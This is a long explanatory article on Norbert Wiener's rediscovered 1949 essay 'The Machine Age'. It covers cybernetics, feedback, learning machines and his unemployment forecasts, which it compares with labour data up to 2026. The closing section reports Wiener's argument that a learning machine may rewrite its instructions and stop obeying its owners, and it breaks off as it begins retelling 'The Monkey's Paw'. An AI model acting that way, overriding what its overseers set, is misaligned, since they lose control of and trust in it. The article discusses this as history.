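# Norbert Wiener's "The Machine Age": the unpublished 1949 essay on thinking machines

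## What is the essay, and how was it lost and found?

Norbert Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949) is an eight-page typescript about how computers would affect factories, factory workers and human control of machines. Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the essay for the *New York Times*, which did not print it at the time. The typescript stayed among his papers at MIT until a scholar came across it in December 2012. The *Times* published excerpts in May 2013.

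Wiener expected machines to do routine work so cheaply that a factory would have no reason to hire a routine worker at any wage. He also expected them to follow orders literally, even foolish ones, and he thought a machine able to learn from experience might come to act against its owners' wishes.

### Wiener in 1949

Wiener was born in Missouri in 1894. His father, a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, taught him mostly at home. He graduated from Tufts at fourteen, earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen and joined MIT in 1919. *Norbert Wiener*, a review in The New York Review of Books, describes him as famous as a child prodigy and again late in life, but comparatively unknown for the thirty years in between, when he did his best work.

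Wiener's second claim to fame grew out of the Second World War. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so a gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to compute that position automatically. They treated the flight path as a series of measurements. An aircraft can't move at random, so each position is correlated with the ones just before it, and those correlations allow a statistical forecast of the next one.

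The device never saw combat, Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman write in Technology and Society, but two ideas came out of the work. One was that controlling a machine is a problem of communication more than of power. Steering a gun, for example, depends on the message that reaches it. The other was feedback, in which a machine receives a measurement of what it has done so that it can correct itself. Wiener learned of feedback from Bigelow in 1941. He and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then argued that the human nervous system works the same way, as when the eye tracks how far a reaching hand still has to go.

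Wiener needed a name for a subject that covered both guns and hands. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 88*, he used "cybernetics" for "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". He formed the word from the Greek for steersman, partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest good feedback devices. The helmsman sets an angle, the engine turns the rudder, and a linkage feeds the rudder's position back to the engine, which stops when the rudder reaches that angle.

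The book was popular with the public despite containing so much mathematics. Wiener's mail increased sharply after 1948, much of it from strangers, and publishers pressed him for more popular writing, according to MIT Libraries' *Norbert Wiener papers* (2021). In *Times obituary*, the mathematician David Kendall remembered driving past an Illinois billboard in 1951 that carried Wiener's portrait with no name under it, evidently because the advertiser thought people would recognize his face.

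By then Wiener was also known as a dissenter. A researcher at a large aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, supplying scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent, and said he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He admitted that his refusal was a formality, since the man could get the paper from the government, but he wanted to raise the moral question in front of other scientists.

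The machines he was writing about barely existed. ENIAC, finished at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and its operators at first set up each new problem by moving cables and switches. A small test machine in Manchester ran the first program held in electronic memory in June 1948, and EDSAC, at Cambridge University, ran its first program in May 1949. The first UNIVAC, the model that introduced many American businesses to computing, did not reach its buyer, the Census Bureau, until 1951. Computers of the period cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, the physicist Seth Lloyd writes in *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* (2019). They did calculations, mostly for scientists and the military, and none ran a factory.

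### The commission and the missing versions

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, asked Wiener to describe for general readers what the coming age of machines would be like. Markel didn't like the draft Wiener sent and asked for another. Wiener wrote one, but the newspaper never ran it. *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), a post on the online library Monoskop, gives this account and offers the typescript for download.

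The accounts agree on this outline but differ on how many times Wiener rewrote the piece. Dusan mentions one rewrite. According to *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*, on the culture site io9, the newspaper asked for a rewrite "and another". The fullest version comes from Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old alarms about new technology. By its account, Markel rejected the first draft, of which no copy survives. He then rejected the second and asked Wiener for a copy of the first, so that somebody could combine the best of the two. Wiener declined, saying this would take an impractical amount of coordination.

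The newsletter's story and io9's can both be right. Markel may have made a second request, as io9 reports, and Wiener may have turned it down. In that case Wiener wrote two drafts, but MIT labeled every page of its scan "version 3, 1949". Both labels refer to the same text, since what Pessimists Archive quotes as the second draft is the essay that survives at MIT.

At least two explanations are possible. Wiener may have written a third text for Markel after all, in which case the story of the refusal is wrong or incomplete. Or the number may count typescripts rather than submissions, so that a retyped or corrected copy of the second draft became version 3. The second explanation requires fewer errors in the retelling, but there is little direct evidence for either. A reprint of the newsletter's article, Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, includes a picture of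 one typed page with handwritten notes at the top, but these could equally be an author's revisions or a filing note.

The accounts are also not independent. Dusan credits the *Times* for the history, and io9 was reporting on the *Times* article, so their agreement about the commission adds little to what the newspaper reported about itself. The newsletter cites no letters. The essay's title, author, length and place in the Wiener papers rest on the manuscript, along with the year and version number that MIT assigns to it. The commission, the rewrite and the failure to print rest on the 2013 retellings, which agree. The loss of the first draft and Wiener's refusal to merge the two rest on the newsletter and its reprint. It remains unknown why Markel disliked the first draft and whether versions 1 and 2 are somewhere in the same boxes.

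Letters between the two men would probably settle the count. MIT's *Norbert Wiener papers*, the online portion of the collection, has 389 items, including folders of correspondence sorted by month. The paper originals are open to researchers.

The eight-page essay was easy to overlook in Wiener's papers, which fill more than seventy boxes. About half of the writings in the collection were never published. MIT Libraries' description of the unpublished material highlights a lecture on communication theory, a speech on computing machines and form, and a memorandum on a proposed computer. A rejected newspaper article would not have stood out. The archive kept the essay with the rest of his papers, so "lost" is a slight exaggeration, but for decades nobody with a reason to care about it wrote about it.

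Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar who studied the philosopher Karl Popper, found the essay in December 2012. The file names of MIT's scan contain the digits 20130205. If those are a date, MIT photographed the pages on 5 February 2013.

### Publication and reception in 2013

In 2013 the *Times* printed excerpts from the essay, and MIT released a scan of the complete manuscript, which dusan lists under a Creative Commons licence that permits non-commercial copying with credit to the source. The scan consists of photographs of typed pages with no searchable text, so anyone quoting from it has to type the words out. The excerpts were far easier to copy, and the early commentary drew on them. One blogger wrote in *More On Robots And Humans* (20 May 2013) that "at least a portion" of the essay had turned up, when in fact all eight pages had.

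Commentators admired the essay. io9 credited Wiener with forecasting the present "with uncanny accuracy" and joked that the *Times* had at last corrected a "grievous error". Vice wrote that the newspaper had "somehow fumbled the whole thing" in 1949 and that sixty years later the warning "seems perfectly timed". The blogger of 20 May called the essay "a burst of clarity".

These writers praised different warnings in the essay. io9 and the blogger led with the passage on factory workers whom nobody would hire at any price and the "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" that Wiener feared would follow. Vice set the essay beside a recent *Mother Jones* article that predicted a robot paradise by 2040, and quoted at length from Wiener's passages on learning machines, genies that will not go back into their bottles, and the choice between humility and arrogance.

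The question of humility also interested the owner of a blog for typewriter enthusiasts, where Wiener's typescript was a natural subject. In *Norbert Wiener's typecast* (2013), he asked whether people had developed computing with humility or with arrogance. Most of those who answered said arrogance, though one defended the volunteers who write free software. Another doubted that artificial intelligence was anywhere near learning by itself. The blogger replied that Wiener and his friends had already built machines that learned, in a sense, in the 1940s and 1950s, since some learning occurs whenever feedback changes how a system handles new information.

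### What readers already had

The essay was lost, but its ideas had been in print all along, and some of them predate the commission. Wiener had already described the fast computer in *Cybernetics* as "an ideal central nervous system" for automatic control, with instruments for senses and motors for muscles. A website later reprinted the passage as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes another passage from the book, in which he wrote that such machines had struck him, long before the public knew of the atomic bomb, as a development of enormous importance "for good and for evil". In August 1949 he described his fears about factory jobs in a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers.

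Wiener published the essay's ideas mainly in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which explained cybernetics to readers without mathematics and set out both of the essay's warnings at book length. The economic warning was that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slave labour, and Wiener considered the automatic machine the equivalent of a slave. To warn about control, he recalled the fairy tales in which people who find a djinnee in a bottle would do better to leave it there. A patient reader could find out whether he reused sentences from the rejected article, because MIT keeps the book's drafts in the same collection as the essay.

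Newspapers carried the message too. On 18 August 1950 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported that Russia and the new "mechanical brains" might together push the United States into a "decade or more of ruin and despair". The story, which the website Afflictor has reprinted, concerned what Wiener called the second industrial revolution, in which machines would replace routine human judgment as earlier machines had replaced muscle.

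The essay's most memorable illustration also reached an audience. The typed page that Freethink shows retells "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story of a talisman that grants a father's wish through his son's death. According to Sueiro Bal, archivist at the New York radio station WNYC, Wiener closed a 1950 lecture at the New York Academy of Medicine with the same talisman, and the station broadcast the lecture. He developed the argument about wishes and machines further, for scientists, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

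## What kind of machine did Wiener expect?

The machine Wiener had in mind in *The Machine Age* was a whole factory. He expected the new machines to make "possible the factory substantially without employees", as quoted by Freethink. He also described this automatic factory, which a computer would run with almost no workers, briefly in *Cybernetics* and in his August 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, and at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he revised in 1954.

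### Old logic and new parts

Wiener did not regard the computer as a new idea. Early in the nineteenth century Charles Babbage planned a computing machine that Wiener considered surprisingly modern, but Babbage had to rely on gears. A long train of gears takes a lot of force to turn, and too little of that force reaches the far end to move anything. A century later the MIT engineer Vannevar Bush got around the problem by putting amplifiers between the stages of a mechanical computer. Wiener compared them to the powered drum that dockers used to unload ships. A docker winds a rope around the turning drum and pulls on one end, and the drum multiplies the pull enough for one person to lift many tons.

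Bush's later machines used vacuum tubes, which were cheaper and more flexible. In a vacuum tube a small voltage controls a large current, so the part of a machine that makes the decisions no longer has to be strong enough to do the work. With enough amplification, signals weaker than those in an ordinary radio could control a steel-rolling mill. An engineer could make the controls as elaborate as the job required without worrying about friction.

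Wiener thought that all of mathematics translates into a series of purely logical steps, and that a machine that carries out such steps can apply them to its own orders as well as to sums, working out which order comes next. The electronic version used the same logic but ran much faster, too fast for a person to step in halfway through. Wiener later wrote that by 1940 he was convinced the automatic factory was on the horizon, and that he had told Bush so.

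### From thermometer to motor

In 1949 a large corporation asked Wiener whether to go into the automatic controls business. Wiener turned the company down, but he told Reuther what technical advice he would have given. The company should build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it instrument readings as numbers, and use its numerical output to turn shafts. Other instruments should then send the shafts' positions back to the computer.

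The instruments were the easy part, because factories already used thermometers, photoelectric cells and paper-thickness gauges. These could send their readings electrically to a distant control room. The computer needed only a device to turn each reading into digits, and such devices existed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener called the problem of artificial sense organs "already effectively solved".

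The computer also needs instructions for handling the numbers. Wiener called supplying them "taping", which we now call programming. It required a highly trained specialist, but he expected each factory to need it more or less once, with partial changes when the plant changed, so the specialist's pay would hardly affect the cost of the product. In May 1950 he introduced an MIT production of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave English the word "robot". According to Radical Philosophy's *Robot Makes Free*, he told the audience that a future airplane factory would need two dozen assembly-line robots and one human "taping expert".

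The computer outputs only more numbers, so the factory would also need effectors, which turn those numbers into physical action. Some, such as motors that open valves, were already familiar. Engineers would have to invent others to do what a hand does with the help of an eye. Wiener sketched one for the car assembly line. The factory would leave a few smooth metal lugs on each car frame. A photoelectric device, following spots of paint, would bring a drill close to the lugs, and the drill would press against them firmly enough to fix its position but not hard enough to do damage. He added that any competent engineer could think of a dozen other ways.

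Finally, the computer needs feedback on what the effectors have done. Feedback is much older than computers. As James Watt's steam engine speeds up, a pair of balls swings outward and moves a lever that partly cuts off the steam. Engineers had also made automatic machines with little or no feedback, such as the ordinary screw machine, but they had designed these one at a time. Wiener thought that feedback and the vacuum tube together gave them a general method for making almost any machine automatic. He wrote that a factory built this way would resemble a complete animal, whereas a computer by itself was more like an isolated brain.

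Wiener was not worried about cost, because nearly every big computer of the time was a new model and design accounted for much of the high price. He guessed that a standard model, made in tens or twenties, would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that a smaller one good enough for factory control would cost a few thousand. Canneries, steel mills and oil refineries already had automatic controls that did roughly the same job. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener had written that the only obstacle to an assembly line without people was engineering effort, about as much as went into radar during the war.

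### A boiler with feedback

An invented example shows how the parts work together. A boiler should stay at 150 °C. A thermometer sends the computer a reading once a minute, and a motor sets the fuel valve. With the valve 40% open, the temperature holds steady. Each percentage point above 40 raises the temperature by half a degree over the next minute, and each point below lowers it by the same amount. The taping contains a single rule, which sets the valve to 40% plus three points for every degree the boiler is too cold, or minus three for every degree it is too hot.

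| Cycle | Thermometer reading | Error | Valve setting | Temperature a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 °C | 8 degrees too cold | 64% | 154 °C |
| 2 | 154 °C | 4 degrees too hot | 28% | 148 °C |
| 3 | 148 °C | 2 degrees too cold | 46% | 151 °C |

Every correction overshoots, but each error is half the size of the one before, so the boiler settles toward 150. The computer needs no information about why the boiler was cold. It would respond the same way to cold water in the pipes or a draft in the room.

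Too large a correction makes the error grow. If the rule added five points per degree instead of three, each error would be one and a half times the last. A boiler 2 degrees too cold would become 3 degrees too hot, then 4.5 degrees too cold, and the swings would keep growing until the valve alternated between fully open and fully shut.

Wiener was particularly interested in this kind of failure because he thought the human body suffers from it too. When some people with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement, reach for a glass of water, their hand swings wider and wider until they cannot lift the glass. To demonstrate the effect, Henry Singleton built a small three-wheeled cart at MIT with two photoelectric cells that steered it toward a light. Turning up the amplification made the cart weave more and more widely. Wiener and his colleagues called it the Moth, or the Bedbug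 when they set it to run away from the light. At the *R.U.R.* performance, Wiener switched on a flashlight and called the cart onto the stage by the name Palomilla. According to a Harvard Crimson report quoted in Radical Philosophy, it repeatedly drove into the curtain.

### Machines that change their own taping

The boiler's computer will keep overshooting because nothing that happens to the boiler changes the rule. A learning machine's instructions change with its experience. As Wiener described it, the machine could use what happened during operation to modify its control tape or make a new one.

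Suppose the boiler's taping includes a second instruction, to compare each change in temperature with the change that was needed. In the first minute the computer opened the valve by an extra 24 points, and the boiler gained 12 degrees when it needed only 8. Two points per degree would have been enough, so the computer replaces the three in its rule with a two. At 154 °C it now sets the valve to 32%, and a minute later the boiler is at exactly 150. If scale builds up in the pipes and the boiler heats more slowly, the computer can find a new number without a visit from the taping expert.

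Ordinary feedback changes what the machine does next, while learning changes the rule it follows. Learning machines worried Wiener because after a while the rule is no longer the one a person wrote.

### What can people put on a tape?

Wiener's general answer in *The Human Use of Human Beings* was that if people can think out a policy in advance, they can put it on a tape. He was writing about dangerous plants, where he thought it better to decide beforehand how to handle an emergency than to rely on the excited judgment of somebody on the spot. He reasoned similarly that if a quality-control procedure is so standard that a clerk can follow it without understanding the logic, a computer can follow it too. He also expected computers to take over most bookkeeping, except in businesses that were too small to afford one or whose work varied so much that almost every job would need a new tape.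 The corner garage was one place where he could not see such machines coming into use.

Wiener was right to be confident about tasks with explicit rules. In a note in *Cybernetics*, which MIT Libraries (2011) quotes, he suggested that a chess machine might play as well as "the vast majority of the human race". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though a person had to move the pieces for it.

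People can easily see a chess piece and pick it up, but they can't explain how they do it. In a 2016 reply to a reader of Language Log's *AI panics*, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that Wiener seriously underestimated the difficulty of pattern recognition, controlling complex robots, and combining the two. Liberman was discussing the 1950 book, but his criticism applies equally to the essay, since a factory without employees needs machines that can see and handle things.

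I think the car frame shows where Wiener went wrong.

Wiener had solved the problem of measuring things, and he treated recognizing them as the same problem. A thermometer gives the temperature directly, but a camera produces hundreds of thousands of numbers, one or more for each point in the picture, and none of them is the position of the door handle. Most of them change whenever the light changes or the car turns. Wiener's lugs and paint spots avoid this difficulty because the factory marks the frame in advance and the machine only has to detect a spot. That can work on an assembly line where every frame is alike, but it doesn't help with a bin of mixed parts.

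Readers of Language Log offered evidence on both sides. One recalled that new robots at Wedgwood's potteries needed months of recalibration before they could stack plates without the stack falling over. Another thought Wiener had not been far off, since General Motors installed its first assembly-line robot in 1961 and Fiat was advertising a car as "built by robots" by the end of the 1970s. But early factory robots mostly repeated fixed movements on identical parts, work that people can put on a tape. They are evidence for Wiener's forecast about the assembly line, but not against Liberman's point about recognition.

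Wiener could also be too pessimistic. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Arthur Samuel (1981) discussed a 1952 paper in which Wiener argued that computers would remain severely limited because they took up so much more space than a brain. Samuel, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM, replied that chips would soon hold a million circuit elements in a square centimeter. He wrote that the automatic factory was still not fully realized, and that computers were mainly used to store and process information, which Wiener had thought they could not do.

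### Skills that nobody can write down

Engineers made progress on recognition by no longer trying to write all the rules. To train a program to find door handles, they collect many photographs in which people have marked the handle. The program combines the numbers from a photograph with many adjustable numbers, which start out roughly random, to produce a guess. A training procedure compares the guess with the marked answer and changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training on enough photographs, the program can find handles in new ones.

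This is similar to the learning boiler, but with millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of one. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody has to write down what a door handle looks like. Wiener's rule about tapes was therefore too narrow. Machines can carry out policies that people have thought out in advance, but they can also learn skills that nobody knows how to spell out, given enough examples or a way to score the results. Wiener partly anticipated this with his machine that constructs its own tape.

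In 2016 Liberman warned that forecasters were still underestimating how hard it would be for machines to communicate as people do. As of 2026, chatbots trained on enormous amounts of text converse fluently on almost any subject. They also write working programs from requests in plain English, so they can do much of the work that Wiener assigned to the taping expert.

Yuri Gurevich writes in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" apparently to distinguish his own research from Wiener's, which was closely tied to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory. Wiener's agenda now dominates the field under the name McCarthy coined. Wiener chose the right subjects but misjudged how long one of them would take.

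*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes Wiener's program as the true predecessor of "embodied intelligence", the effort to build AI that senses and acts in the physical world. A robot of this kind has much the same job as Wiener's drill. It must find a part and touch it firmly without breaking it, but its designers want it to do this without the spots of paint.

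## Was Wiener right that machines would put people out of work?

Wiener was right that machines would take over much routine work, but badly wrong about how soon this would cause mass unemployment. He expected a crisis by about 1970 at the latest, but American unemployment was lower that year than in 1949. His claim about wages has held up better. Since 2022 there has been some evidence, still disputed, that AI is making it harder for young people to get office jobs.

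### Three claims in one argument

Wiener thought the machines might leave the routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price". In the passage that io9 reprinted, he attributed the cruelty not to the machines alone but to their combination with factories' existing practice of valuing people by what their work would sell for. By that measure, somebody whose work sells for nothing is worth nothing. He added that even a future with plenty of mechanical services would not make up for the pain of getting there unless people were "both humane and intelligent".

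Wiener argued that machines could do people's work, that wages for that work would collapse, and that mass unemployment would follow. Each of these claims can be true without the next. Automatic telephone exchanges, for example, did the work of operators without causing mass unemployment, because other employers were hiring.

Wiener based his claim about wages on a comparison of machines with slaves. He argued that a person who competes with a machine has to work for about as little as the machine costs to run. He was less explicit about how low wages would lead to a general slump. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which Language Log quotes at length, he wrote that the depression would ruin many industries, possibly even those that had profited from the machines. Presumably he thought that people without wages couldn't buy the products. He also saw nothing in business tradition to stop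 an industrialist from making a quick profit and getting out before the crash.

### The letter to Reuther

Wiener tried to do something about this before he published the book. On 13 August 1949, he wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther that refusing to advise the corporation would achieve little by itself, since others would soon suggest the same obvious method to manufacturers.

He therefore proposed to Reuther that the union either help produce the machines itself and direct the profits to an organization that worked for the benefit of labor, or try to suppress the ideas completely. Wiener promised to support either policy without pay. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener thought he would probably have to look for an industrial group with a decent labor policy, but he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the invention.

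Suppression was a poor option by Wiener's own reasoning, because he also told Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air". Ownership was more promising, because people could live on a share of what the machines earned even if machines drove down the price of their work. But the union would have needed to own a lot of machines, and Wiener did not explain how it would pay for them.

Reuther telegraphed back that he was interested and wanted to meet once the union had finished negotiating with Ford. But Wiener's outreach to the unions never produced the coordinated planning he thought necessary, and it left him frustrated with labor leaders' limited view of automation, according to a paper quoted in Jonah Sinick's post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013). Sinick was doing research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers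 of AI. A commenter on the post was unimpressed by Wiener's effort, which seemed to amount to a few letters to two or three officials.

### Forecasts with dates

Wiener told Reuther that a critical situation was bound to arise in "some ten to twenty years". He said a war could bring large-scale unemployment within two years, because factories would have to replace workers who had joined the services with machines. He repeated the longer estimate in the 1950 book, but warned that such dates were largely economic matters on which he was no expert. He was much more confident about the size of the slump, writing that the depression of the thirties would "seem a pleasant joke" next to it.

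Business leaders were starting to take Wiener seriously. Time reported that the Society for the Advancement of Management made him guest of honor at a Manhattan dinner in the early 1950s. He warned again that if war took workers from their jobs, machines would replace them and stay after the fighting ended, because the machines would be cheaper and more efficient. According to the magazine, this audience did not laugh, though earlier ones had dismissed him as an alarmist.

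Another speaker, Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, was more specific than Wiener. He estimated that the new machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and 16.5% of white-collar workers. He expected them to replace about 7.5 million people within ten years, or about one in eight employed Americans. Remington Rand's UNIVAC computer could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. A vice president of the company was calmer than Gulick and argued that new tools had always come into use gradually, but he did not mention how many payroll clerks the machine would replace.

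### What happened by 1970

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an average unemployment rate for each year.

| Year | US unemployment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 5.9% | Recession; Wiener writes to Reuther |
| 1951 | 3.3% | Korean War |
| 1953 | 2.9% | Korean War ends in July |
| 1954 | 5.5% | Recession after the war |
| 1958 | 6.8% | Highest annual rate of the period |
| 1961 | 6.7% | Recession; public alarm about automation grows |
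| 1969 | 3.5% | Vietnam War |
| 1970 | 4.9% | Twenty-one years after the letter |

In 1933 the rate had been about 25%, so nothing in these two decades came close to the slump Wiener predicted.

The Korean War is an imperfect test of Wiener's two-year forecast, because he had in mind something closer to a third world war. Still, the armed forces more than doubled, to over 3.5 million people, and employers faced the shortage of workers that he thought would push them into automation. They responded mainly by hiring. Factories added about three million jobs between 1949 and 1953, and they could hardly have automated as Wiener feared with the few computers that then existed. When the soldiers came home, unemployment rose for a year and then fell.

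Factory employment did drop by about a million between 1953 and 1961. The paper that Sinick quotes describes more than a million workers, including 160,000 of Reuther's members, losing their jobs in a first wave of automation. It dates the historic decline in the number of industrial workers to the 1960s. That date is wrong for manufacturing as a whole, which added more than three million jobs between 1961 and 1969 and did not reach peak employment until 1979. Manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs did fall over the period, from roughly three in ten to one in four, because other employers grew faster.

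These totals don't measure how many people machines replaced, because a replaced worker may find another job. But they are hard to reconcile with Gulick's forecast. If machines had replaced anything like 78% of the men in large factories by the early 1960s, factories would not have employed more people than when he spoke.

The alarm of the early 1960s had a similar weakness. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a 1963 photograph in *Life* magazine of a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. The country had 180 of these machines, so even if each had replaced 18 people, the total would have been 3,240 jobs.

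President Johnson appointed a commission to study the question. In 1966 it rejected the argument that technology was causing a great deal of unemployment, though it called technological change a major factor in displacing particular workers. It found that unemployment mostly affected people with little education or skill, and it worried that technology might strand them. Wiener had worried about the same people, but far fewer of them were out of work than he had expected.

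### Why didn't the jobs run out?

Sinick thinks that Wiener relied on a single argument that seemed strong and ignored the ways in which an economy adjusts. Sinick borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten hot dogs in ten buns. If a machine halves the labor in a hot dog, making the same ten takes ten fewer units. But some of the displaced workers can move to making buns, so that all thirty units of labor are still employed and now produce fifteen hot dogs in fifteen buns.

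The example assumes that people want fifteen hot dogs. Akst recounts that in the 1960s the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that there had to be a limit to what people would buy. Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, replied, correctly so far, that with a little advance warning people could think up reasonable ways to spend the money.

The example also works only if a person who used to make hot dogs can make buns, and no machine makes buns more cheaply. These conditions mostly held in Wiener's time because machines could do only some kinds of work. They may not hold if a machine can do nearly everything the displaced worker can do. One of Sinick's commenters pointed to horses, which had no new industry to move into when engines replaced them.

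Another commenter replied that Sinick was calling a forecast false before its condition had been met. Wiener had written in *Cybernetics* that the second industrial revolution would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". The commenter argued that by 2013 machines had devalued mainly human limbs. Sinick answered that computers had already taken over some mental work, such as finding travel directions, and that Wiener seemed to expect trouble soon.

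Sinick was right about the timing, since Wiener gave ten to twenty years in writing more than once. But the commenter's point still matters for the argument. If Wiener's main mistake was to think machines would soon recognize and handle objects as people do, we can learn little from the years before 1970 about what happens when machines can do most routine work. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) still treats the net effect of AI on jobs as uncertain, because machines can replace workers while the productivity gains increase demand for other work.

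### A job that doesn't pay the rent

Even if everyone finds another job, Wiener could be right about wages. In an invented example, a woman packs 20 crates an hour for $20, so each crate costs the factory $1 in wages. A new machine packs a crate for 20 cents, including its purchase price, power and repairs. The factory will now pay her at most 20 times 20 cents, or $4 an hour.

She looks elsewhere, but so do all the other packers, and restaurants can fill their kitchens at $6 an hour. She takes a job washing dishes 40 hours a week and earns $240, but her rent and food cost $400.

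The economy has adjusted much as in the hot dog example. The worker has moved to another job, and the country packs as many crates as before and washes more dishes. Official statistics count her as employed. If she had stopped looking for work, they would not count her as unemployed, because the unemployment rate covers only people who are available for work and have recently looked for it. So the rate can stay low while wages for routine work collapse.

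Wiener's phrase "at any price" can even be literally true. Suppose each person on the packing line costs the factory $5 an hour in floor space, insurance and supervision. The woman's hour of packing saves only $4 in machine costs, so the factory would lose $1 an hour even if she worked for free.

Cheap machines also lower prices, which helps her, but packing is a small part of the price of food and no part of her rent. One of Sinick's commenters suggested that wages might fall to a penny an hour, and the reply was that nobody would work for that, so the wage would have to be higher. This doesn't follow, because refusing to pack for $4 would leave the woman out of work without making her packing more valuable to the factory.

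Many American men did experience a milder version of this. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. Much of the fall reflects men who left the workforce for good when factory jobs disappeared, and 2009 was during a severe recession. Imports and competition from new workers also played a part, so machines explain only some of it. The fall came after 1970, mostly outside the period in which Wiener expected his crisis, and the unemployment rate alone would not have shown it.

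### Young office workers since 2022

Wiener wrote in 1950 that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar work. Modern AI is a better test of this claim than the computers of the 1960s, because it can write, translate and program. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed American evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

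After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%.

The shortfall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge already written down in textbooks or standard procedures. This fits Wiener's prediction about routine judgment fairly well, except that many of the people affected are not the workers "of mediocre attainments" he had in mind, since software developers are among the most exposed.

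Wages have not followed his prediction so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change in employment but not in base pay. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they note that base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. It also leaves out anyone who didn't get a job. Research from Britain, cited by Wyonch (2026) for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, hints at falling pay. It found that the extra pay for AI-exposed tasks shrank by 12% between 2017 and 2024, though more than half of that period came before ChatGPT.

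French employers have also cut back on hiring young people. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29. Permanent hires in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. This drop in both hiring and departures hurts people still looking for a first permanent job, but it helps explain why the Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between heavy users of AI and other firms.

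Canadian data suggest that AI is not the reason young workers have had a harder time than older ones. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, used Statistics Canada's monthly household survey to compare jobs that AI might replace, jobs it might assist and jobs it hardly affects. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment grew by about 5% among workers aged 15 to 29 and by 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Within each age group, the differences between the three kinds of job were not statistically significant. A later Statistics Canada study of hiring found little evidence that AI had caused the decline among young people, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported in November 2026.

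Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the American gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Remote work is another possible cause, since many of the jobs most exposed to AI are easy to do from home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking countries and found that the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared once they separated it from the effect of remote work, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, partly with data from Lambert and Schindler, and still found the gap.

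## Why did Wiener think people could lose control of machines?

Wiener argued in *The Machine Age* that the automatic factory could ruin its owner as well as its workers, for two reasons. A machine may do exactly what its owner asks when the owner has asked for the wrong thing. A machine that learns may also stop doing what its owner asks. More careful orders would prevent the first problem but do little about the second, because the machine would have rewritten its orders.

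### A wish for £200

Wiener wrote, in a line that io9 reprinted, that machines will do what we ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story he retold at more length in his 1960 article for *Science*.

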